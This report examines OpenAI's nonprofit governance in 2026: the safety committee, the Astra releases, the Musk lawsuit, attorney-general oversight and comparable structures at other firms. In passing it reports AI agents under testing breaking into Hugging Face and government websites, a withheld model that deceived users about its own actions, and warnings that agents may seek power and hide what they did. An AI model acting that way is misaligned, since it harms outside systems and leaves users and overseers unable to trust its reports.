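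The incident reflects less badly on the committee than a failure to restrain greedy managers would. The warnings apparently did not reach the leaders who needed them, so those leaders could not have passed them on to the committee. There is also no public evidence that anyone resumed the tests to please investors. But the committee did not need to know about these particular agents to ask which kinds of test ran without monitors. Asking this is part of overseeing safety practices, and a small staff could have done it months earlier.

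OpenAI responded with clearer rules on when employees must report a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The published description of these rules gives the committee no role. That makes sense for emergencies, since part-time directors cannot respond to an alert within half an hour. But the committee could take part in slower decisions, such as whether to restart a dangerous test several days later.

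### The pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI also slowed development of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. Early in August, it determined that Astra might have what the Preparedness Framework calls "Critical" cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped much of its work on Astra until it could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI described the cost and the delays to its research as significant.

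On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the largest run was still on hold. It restarted the run two days later, according to Not For Private Gain. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold. This meant that, with suitable tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to limit access to the most advanced of these abilities (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). By 4 September, about a month after the pause, it had released Astra (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

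CNMO科技 reported that the committee had the final say over new models, including Astra. If so, it must at least have allowed the release. OpenAI has not published the committee's reasons or any conditions it attached, so outsiders cannot tell whether it shaped the release or accepted the company's plan.

The committee had little written guidance for this decision. The Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for a Critical model, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. In August OpenAI promised an update, but Not For Private Gain found that the company had classified Astra as Critical without making one. The coalition thought OpenAI was improvising its safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI had promised a safety framework that the committee would approve, so the committee may share responsibility for not keeping the framework up to date with the models.

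Another concern was whether people could still monitor Astra. Press reports suggested that a new technique made the model cheaper and more capable but made its reasoning harder to follow. Not For Private Gain treated this as a rumor and argued that, if true, the choice would be hard to justify after Hugging Face. A cheaper model earns more, but less readable reasoning makes it harder for safety staff to find problems and report them to the committee.

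### Christiano's reasons for joining

Five days after Fadilpašić reported Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. From 2017 to 2021, he had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He joined Kolter as the second committee member who could assess technical evidence for himself.

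Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, thought the danger was close because AI may soon be able to do AI research without people, and each improved generation could then help build the next. He thought full automation might be several months to several years away. He wrote that in the six months after that, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

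His other reason was that developers train agents to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and conceal what they have done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility". He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He presented these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

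He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". In his statement, he said the steps developers can take include slowing development when necessary, sharing evidence about risks and working toward common safety standards. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the other committee members, the board and the company's leaders took the issues seriously.

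Christiano's view of the danger makes him more likely than most directors to accept a costly delay. But he is one of five members, and he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't easily judge the committee this way, because they know it has delayed models but not which ones or why.

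### A withheld model and a letter from dismissed staff

On 28 September 2026, nineteen days after the announcement of Christiano's appointment, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Kobie (2026) wrote in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that it was more deceptive than earlier versions and failed to tell users about things it had or had not done.

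This is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a finished product for safety reasons, but neither article attributes the decision to the committee. Managers may have decided by themselves, perhaps because they expected the committee to object, in which case it influenced the decision without issuing a formal order. The company also had other reasons to be careful. Kobie describes further incidents in which its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites. Withholding the update probably cost less than withholding the original Astra would have, since customers could keep using the earlier model.

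In October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee. Two of the three had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety organizations. The three asked OpenAI to bring in independent auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and state clearly how employees may work with outsiders.

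They had an obvious interest in how people understood their dismissal. In the letter, they deny leaking information to the press and dispute suggestions that they dealt improperly with outside organizations or an executive's email. Their warning matters to the committee even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them. Safety staff are the committee's main source of information apart from senior managers, and other employees may become more cautious when they do not understand why colleagues lost their jobs.

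Outside assessors could give the committee another source of information. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

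The pilot would help the committee most if assessors could report serious findings directly to Kolter. With that access, an assessor who had noticed the agents' behavior in May could have told him before the tests resumed in July, even though the company's leaders had not yet understood the danger.

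## Who can hold the directors to account

If the nonprofit's directors put investors ahead of humanity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California would have the clearest right to take them to court. Elon Musk sued as a donor and lost in May 2026 because he filed too late. No court has yet decided whether the directors have served the mission.

### Why humanity cannot sue

The beneficiaries of a charity usually can't sue when its directors misspend its money. A child can sue the trustee of a family trust for this because the trust names the child as a beneficiary, but a charity for a city's poor may help thousands of people, none of whom has a right to a particular meal or bed. If all of them could sue, the charity might spend its money on lawyers, and the first person to settle would give away a claim that belonged to everyone. American law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to public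 officials.

More than eight billion people could claim to be beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, and they want different things from AI. A translator who has lost work might accuse the directors of moving too fast, while a patient waiting for a new drug might accuse them of moving too slowly.

The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, makes exceptions for suits by a fellow trustee, by the person who created a charitable trust, and by anyone with a "special interest" in enforcing the trust. A special interest must set the person apart from the general public, as living in a home run by the charity might.

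If the directors let the company release a dangerous model because they wanted a higher share price before a stock-market listing, most people who objected could bring only part of the complaint to court.

| Who objects | What they could ask a court to decide |
|---|---|
| A member of the public | Whether the model injured them personally |
| A donor | Whether OpenAI broke a condition attached to the donation |
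| A stockholder with a large enough stake | Whether the company's directors balanced profit and public benefit lawfully |
| A dissenting director of the nonprofit | Possibly, whether the other directors broke their duty |
| An attorney general | Whether the nonprofit's directors kept to its purpose |

The nonprofit has more than enough stock to sue the company's directors, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing themselves. Kolter or Christiano might be able to sue as a dissenting director. California law expressly allows directors of California nonprofit corporations to do this, but OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so it is less certain that they could. The other directors could also respond by voting them off the board.

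### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could ask a court to block a transaction, make directors repay losses or remove them from office. Their October 2025 agreements with OpenAI make it easier for them to tell whether they need to. Leaders of the nonprofit and the company must meet regularly with both offices, and the nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it approves certain major changes. California's attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, which makes it possible to examine a complicated deal on a small budget.

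These powers have already had an effect without a lawsuit. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta described an 18-month investigation, followed by concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. But he and Kathy Jennings, his counterpart in Delaware, had unusual leverage then, because OpenAI needed them not to object before its investors' deadline. OpenAI has less reason to hurry now that the recapitalization is complete. Reversing it would be drastic, so a threat to sue over a particular breach is more believable than a threat to undo the deal.

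An attorney general is better placed to stop directors from enriching themselves than from being too optimistic about safety, because self-enrichment is much easier to prove. If a director steered a contract to a company they partly owned, the attorney general would have documents and a price to compare with other offers. If the directors released a model after deciding that a 1% risk of disaster was acceptable, they could say that they had informed themselves and used their judgment, and courts usually defer to such decisions.

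### Two states and eight billion people

Voters in California and Delaware elect the only two officials who can readily enforce the nonprofit's duty to humanity. The two states have about 40 million people, half of one percent of the world's population. Other governments can regulate the models OpenAI sells in their countries, as the European Union does, but they have no similar role in making sure an American charity serves its purpose.

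Bonta's statement also welcomed a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California". That helps people everywhere by keeping the nonprofit within reach of Bonta's office, which negotiated with it. It also keeps jobs and tax revenue in the state. Because California taxes employees' gains when they sell stock, its budget would benefit from a successful listing but not from a long delay to a profitable model.

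The interests of humanity and of an attorney general's voters would conflict if, say, a new model were safe for English speakers but gave dangerous medical advice in Swahili. Under the nonprofit's purpose, a patient in Tanzania matters as much as one in San Diego. An attorney general who fought for the Tanzanian patient would be doing the job properly, but would have little to show voters for it. People not yet born are in an even weaker position.

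The mismatch matters more for the distribution of AI's benefits than for catastrophes. Catastrophes threaten Californians along with everyone else, while the people who lose out on the benefits may live far from the voters in either state.

### Musk's claim as a donor

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed a new suit in federal court that August. California's attorney general declined to join him. The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed some of his claims in 2025, including one for breach of fiduciary duty.

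Two claims against Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI went to the jury, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting them, a claim that could succeed only if the jury found against OpenAI.

Musk sued as a donor who had given $38 million, and did not claim to represent humanity. A university donor can't normally complain about how the university spends the gift. But if the donor gives the money specifically for malaria research and the university builds a stadium with it, the donor may have a charitable trust to enforce. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Musk had always intended to support either a nonprofit alone or one that controlled any for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had placed no restrictions on his donations. Sam Teller, Musk's former chief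 of staff, testified that he had not heard of any.

Even a victory on these claims would have settled only part of the question about the directors. The American Bazaar described the trial as being about whether and when the defendants had made and broken promises to Musk. Gonzalez Rogers also said the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the trial's scope.

Another weakness of private enforcement was that the plaintiff could have a personal stake in the outcome. Musk sought about $150 billion, according to KTVU. His lawyers told the judge that he planned to give any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit, but she replied that they must either drop the case or accept that Musk himself would receive the money. When Musk's lawyer Molo told the jury "we are not asking for money", she ordered him to retract the statement or give up the claim for billions. An attorney general who recovered a charity's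 losses would normally try to return the money to charitable use. Musk also owned a rival AI developer, xAI, which stood to gain if the court weakened OpenAI.

The remedies Musk requested in his lawsuit could have changed who governed OpenAI. They included removing Altman from the board and ending OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

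### What an expert said a board should do

David Schizer, the former law school dean who testified for Musk, gave the trial's fullest account of a nonprofit director's job. He said directors owe the organization care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They oversee the people who manage the organization, rather than managing it themselves, and one of their most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. He said it is appropriate for them to dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission.

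Schizer thought OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice in several ways, assuming Musk's lawyers proved the facts they had asked him to consider. Piedmont Exedra reported that much of his testimony concerned two transactions with Microsoft: its $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 recapitalization. He said the nonprofit had given up significant value in both without adequately assessing what it received in return.

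Randall Jackson, one of Microsoft's lawyers, challenged Schizer's expertise on the grounds that he knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Jackson also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its duty.

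Schizer made the stronger argument about the directors' duty. A charity that sells a $10 million building for $6 million has lost $4 million, even if $6 million pays for everything it planned to do. But he criticized the board's process, and a poor process does not prove that a better one would have produced a better price. He was also a paid witness, at $1,500 an hour, and estimated he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 so far.

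OpenAI called two law professors of its own. Daniel Hemel of New York University said it was "pretty much the norm" for large nonprofits to have for-profit affiliates. John Coates of Harvard said the nonprofit had benefited from creating one, and that $60 million had grown into $200 billion. Neither answer refutes Schizer's point, because a charity can sensibly own a business and still give too much of it to Microsoft.

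### OpenAI's defence and the verdict

OpenAI denied ever promising to remain only a nonprofit. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company in 2017, provided he controlled it, and that any charitable trust had ended with his last contribution in September 2020. She also said that "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general" oversaw the nonprofit. Altman testified that he had helped create one of the largest charities in the world, so he found it hard to understand how anyone could accuse him of stealing one.

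Musk had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, and OpenAI argued that any harm had taken place before 2021. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, the court found that he knew, or reasonably should have known, about the shift toward a for-profit structure years before he sued.

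The jury answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). It did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, or whether the nonprofit had received a fair price from Microsoft. OpenAI won the case, but the verdict does not clear its directors on any of these questions.

Musk's delay does not prevent an attorney general from suing either. Section 12596 of California's Government Code generally gives the attorney general ten years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so California could challenge Microsoft's January 2023 investment as late as January 2033. The 2025 recapitalization would be harder for California to challenge because its attorney general examined the deal and chose not to object.

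Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal, and no ruling on one was publicly known by early December 2026. Even if the court agreed that he had sued in time, he would probably still need to prove his accusations at a new trial.

### The first mission report

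People who cannot sue can still complain to an attorney general, but they need to know what the directors have done. The October 2025 agreements require the company to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission. A year had passed by 28 October 2026, but as of early December, no document that OpenAI presents as this report appears to be public.

OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of announcements, includes a "Community safety report" dated 30 October, two days after the anniversary. The announcement's title also mentions new protections for teenagers, which suggests the report is about protecting users rather than the mission as a whole. OpenAI might also read "annually" as once per calendar year, which would give it until the end of December.

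Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to describe occasions when directors' duties to the two boards had conflicted and what the directors decided. It also asked for figures on the staff and money that support the safety committee, which readers could compare from year to year. These details would help outsiders judge the directors, who could supply much of this without revealing how a model works.

Anthropic has published a similar document, the *Public Benefit Report* (2026), though under no agreement with these two attorneys general. It assesses the company against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and ends with a commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the company's directors. A company's assessment of itself is weak evidence, but a signed commentary at least lets readers see whether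 the people meant to supervise the company have any complaints. OpenAI could publish a similar commentary by Kolter's committee.

### Twenty promises, five confirmed

The most thorough public check on OpenAI's promises comes from its critics. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated the company's compliance with each of the 20 concessions it had made to the attorneys general.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
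|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | OpenAI keeps its headquarters in California and the Charter on its website |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Its leaders meet the attorneys general, and dual directors receive training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | It reduces risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | It has conflict-of-interest policies and three committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | It follows the mission-only rule, gives the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and has a majority of independent directors |
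| To be determined | 2 | It appoints a second director to the nonprofit's board alone, and publishes a mission report |

The coalition could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the promises. Its rating "presumed compliant" mostly means it had seen no sign of a breach. For example, it gave this rating to the meetings with the attorneys general without knowing how often they took place or what they covered. It also could not read the unpublished contracts on the safety committee's approval right and the company's support for the nonprofit.

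The five promises the coalition could confirm are mostly ones that anyone can check from outside, such as the location of an office. The doubtful ones include those that matter most when profit and the mission conflict. OpenAI may still have kept them, since the coalition was working from public information and has campaigned against the restructuring. The attorneys general can ask for the missing documents, but they have not published a review that would show whether they have asked.

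The rating on a second separate director is already out of date, because Christiano joined the nonprofit's board six days after the review.

The review also describes how OpenAI weakened a safety promise while making it easier to enforce. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they break it. To comply, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, separate from its older Preparedness Framework. The new framework omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. It also applies mainly to models used outside the company, so it is poorly suited to the July attack on Hugging Face by models under internal testing.

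### Official inquiries

Several public bodies were examining OpenAI in 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card* and Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026).

| Who | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| US House Oversight Committee | Altman's business dealings | Investigation opened in May 2026 |
| Ten state attorneys general | Altman's possible self-dealing, ahead of the stock-market listing | They have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine it |
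| 42 state attorneys general | User safety, data practices and the protection of children | Under way in June 2026 |
| California's attorney general | The Hugging Face incident | Investigation announced by early September and described as open in late October |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Safety incidents, privacy and safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | Demands for documents served on 14 October 2026 |

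The first two inquiries concern directors' conflicts of interest, but neither is mainly meant to enforce the nonprofit's purpose. Congress can question Altman and publish what it learns, but it cannot remove a director of a private charity. The SEC exists largely to protect investors, so it might make OpenAI tell people buying shares that Altman owns part of a supplier, without considering whether the contract with that supplier was good for humanity.

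The inquiries into users' safety could also involve a company that no charity controls, and the FTC's inquiry covers Anthropic too. California's investigation concerns the directors most directly, because the attorney general's office can enforce the mission-only rule and demand to know what the safety committee did. But the attorney general could treat the incident as a matter of cybersecurity or compliance with SB 53 and never examine the directors.

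Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that a special legal structure changes much. He compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". This conclusion is too sweeping if it means that the companies never give up revenue for safety, since OpenAI withheld a finished model in September 2026. But if it is right about most decisions, laws that apply to every AI developer may restrain OpenAI more than its duty to humanity does.

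### The Public Citizen lawsuit

Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a broader lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. As of early December, no ruling was publicly known.

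The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They therefore don't need to show that OpenAI's directors broke a charitable duty. A victory would also restrain OpenAI's competitors, whereas if the mission were enforced against OpenAI alone, a less careful company might take its place.

The nonprofits still have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, so fear of future extinction is not enough. The California Supreme Court made this somewhat easier for organizations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), when it held that staff time diverted to fighting an unfair practice could count as a loss. The nonprofits may be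 able to use that ruling, but their right to sue would then depend on their own lost staff time, even though the question they want decided concerns everyone.

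## Other firms where mission guardians can override investors

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit choose one another, and investors cannot dismiss them. This is partly because the founders set up a charity and only later needed billions of dollars. But other firms with different histories have also given people power to put a mission ahead of investors, so some of OpenAI's difficulties may come from this design rather than its history.

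### Guardians who answer to themselves

Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, who consider OpenAI's lack of a kill switch a defect, compared these firms in May 2026. They call people "self-appointed mission guardians" if they choose their own successors and can override investors to pursue a social mission. At OpenAI, the guardians are the nonprofit's directors.

In law and economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can usually dismiss the agent. A company's directors are roughly the agents of its stockholders. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because the people they are supposed to serve cannot replace them. Pay doesn't give guardians an incentive to serve those people either. Stockholders can tie a chief executive's bonus to the share price, but nobody has a comparable measure of benefit to humanity.

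Critics usually expect mission guardians to give way when the mission becomes expensive, because the company needs money, partners and skilled employees. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they argue that guardians with nobody to restrain them may also overreach, harming investors and setting back their own mission at the same time. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble". They know of only three firms that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

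### The ice cream maker's independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for its progressive politics. The conglomerate Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to give it an unusual board of eleven. Unilever appointed two members, including the chief executive. The other nine were independent directors, who elected their own successors and could lose their seats only if a majority of them agreed. Unilever controlled finances and operations, while the board was responsible for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity.

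For two decades, Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory that the local economy depended on.

On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law forbids sellers from discriminating by location, so in practice the company could leave the territories only by leaving Israel too. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, which the independent directors publicly disowned.

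At least six US states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. The directors' decision to end sales in Israel and the territories also led to a lawsuit by the licensee, Avi Zinger. Unilever settled it in June 2022 by giving him the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's there indefinitely under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

The directors sued Unilever in July 2022, settled that December and sued again in November 2024. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In January 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

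Fried and Reiter describe the directors as "fully insulated" from investors, but this ending suggests they were not, unless the court restores them. OpenAI's nonprofit is better protected because it can veto bylaw amendments that disproportionately harm its Class N rights.

The damage to Unilever is also hard to measure. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company had just published disappointing results, and the news report Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in their study.

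### Did OpenAI's board fail in the same way?

Fried and Reiter also see two crises at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the investors by dismissing Altman. Altman then returned, most of the directors left, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually started competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused either crisis.

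The investors risked losing money but did not suffer a lasting loss. When employees sold shares in February 2024, the company's valuation was well above the previous year's.

Whether the directors set back their own mission depends on what they were trying to do. Fried and Reiter think the directors dismissed Altman at least partly out of concern about safety, though they allow that the directors may just have disliked him. The testimony and the WilmerHale review point mainly to a loss of trust. If the directors wanted a chief executive they could believe, they failed, but they obtained an investigation and kept Altman off the board for almost four months. If they wanted safer AI, the later departure of safety researchers was a more serious failure. Murati's departure is a weak example of this, because she had asked for Altman's return and stayed until the following year.

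The two boards also failed for different reasons. Ben & Jerry's directors had limited legal powers, so Unilever could work around them by transferring the Israeli business. OpenAI's directors had full legal control of the company but could not make its employees stay. These failures are weak evidence that self-appointed guardians are the problem, especially since Ben & Jerry's board had worked tolerably for twenty years. Fried and Reiter accept that such arrangements can work for a time, or even indefinitely.

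Their study is mostly about the risk to investors, and they acknowledge not knowing whether society is better off if OpenAI's guardians are fully insulated. Some harm to investors is to be expected, because guardians who never cost investors anything would not be an effective check on them.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good, because competitors will take up any profitable project those companies abandon. This objection is strong when the danger comes from a technology that several companies can build, but weaker when it comes from one company's carelessness. If OpenAI had contained its own agents, competitors would not have broken into Hugging Face instead.

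Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI will soon have another crisis like the one in 2023, and they think its directors may be tempted to put profit first. The people who chose the new directors presumably expected them to behave differently from the old ones. Engineers can also take abandoned projects to other companies. But Fried and Reiter expect the risk of another crisis to grow over decades, because nobody can predict who will be on the board. In 2000, nobody would have imagined that Ben & Jerry's directors would fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

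### Charities that need their companies to make money

Foundations have controlled some large companies for decades with much less conflict. The Milton Hershey School Trust has roughly 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey and uses the income from its shares to support a school. Its trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. It has four purposes: to give the company's business and research a stable basis, and to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter point out that the foundation can achieve the first simply by keeping control of the company, while the other three depend on money from it.

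Even these charities do not always want what other shareholders want. In 2002 the Hershey trustees planned to sell their controlling stake so that the school's wealth would not depend on one company. Hershey's share price jumped, but Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees abandoned the sale. The sale would probably have benefited both the school and the other shareholders.

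Hershey and Novo Nordisk show that a charity can control a successful company. But OpenAI's nonprofit may have to hold back a profitable product to fulfill its purpose, and neither of those charities does.

### Control for income and control for a purpose

*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Orberg, February 2025) distinguishes two reasons for a nonprofit to control a business. An "income-generating" business supplies money for the nonprofit's charitable work elsewhere. A "socially-oriented" business carries out the social purpose itself, and the nonprofit controls it to make sure it does. The nonprofit's charitable work is then to supervise the managers and prevent investors from changing the mission. It doesn't need to give much money away, and would usually leave profits in the business.

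Eldar and Orberg put Novo Nordisk in the first group and OpenAI in the second. Since the recapitalization, OpenAI has belonged to both. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. But the nonprofit also gets its wealth from the company's stock and has hired staff mainly to give money away.

The two roles can be separated. The nonprofit could make all its planned grants with only its ordinary shares, and could stop a dangerous release with only its Class N stock and safety powers. The mission depends more on the Class N stock and safety powers, while most of the nonprofit's staff and spending go to the work that the ordinary shares fund.

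The clothing company Patagonia also combines the two types, but it divides the roles between two organizations. A purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people, controls the company. A separate nonprofit receives the profits and spends them on environmental causes. The trust can therefore choose a more expensive way of making clothes without reducing its own budget for grants. The division was partly a response to tax law, and the founding family still guides both organizations. But if OpenAI divided the roles this way, directors who delayed a model would no longer reduce the value of a fund that they also give away.

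US law generally bars a private foundation from owning more than 20% of a business, but lets other nonprofits control businesses with few safeguards against outside investors. Eldar and Orberg propose making it easier for nonprofits to control income-generating businesses and adding stronger safeguards for socially oriented ones. They argue that reforms should focus on making nonprofits independent of investors in the business, rather than of donors or founders.

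This would address some of the pressure on OpenAI's directors. But a rule that applied only to investors would miss directors whose own companies buy from OpenAI or sell to it, and would leave the nonprofit with its large stake. The rule also would not have prevented the reversal of Altman's dismissal. The three outside directors held no equity in 2023 and were independent enough to vote against him, but they still needed the employees' support.

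Fried and Reiter, by contrast, recommend giving investors a way to remove guardians who go too far. They use OpenAI as a warning about guardians whom investors can't remove, while the other two scholars use it as a warning about investors who can undermine a mission.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, could design their company without first converting a charity. In 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and is meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Paul Christiano, one of the original five trustees, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026.

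Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors through a special class of stock that gives it no share of the profits. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how control has worked since the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. The seven founders together have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which lets them choose the other three directors. Amazon, Google and several suppliers hold Class N shares, which carry no general voting rights. OpenAI uses the same name for the stock that gives its nonprofit control.

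One of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote, so they choose their own members, as OpenAI's board does, although Anthropic did not inherit a charity's board. If founders don't want investors to choose the guardians, and no outside body does so, the existing guardians are the obvious people to choose them. OpenAI's history therefore doesn't fully explain why its board appoints its own members.

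The trustees also have to use their power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous piece, reported on 7 October that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by stockholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. Although the trust was entitled to a majority of the seats, its directors would have lost any vote that split the board along those lines.

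#### Who can change the trust

Originally, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could amend its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's legal advisers called this a "failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), and Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. The advisers did not disclose the required majority, but wrote that it would increase over time.

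In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that under the arrangements for the public listing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that employees other than the founders would receive a class of stock that votes only on "certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right, people inside Anthropic can do by voting what OpenAI's staff did in 2023 by threatening to leave. That would be more orderly, but it would leave the trust dependent on the people it is supposed to supervise.

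Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that once most of the founders have left and their special stock no longer exists, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover harder.

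#### What the trust can stop

*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, says that Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions. Fried and Reiter, writing before the listing, found that the trust had a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions but no vetoes like those of OpenAI's nonprofit. Both descriptions may be right, because the trust's four directors can vote down anything that needs approval from the seven-member board. But a model release might never come to a board vote, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly.

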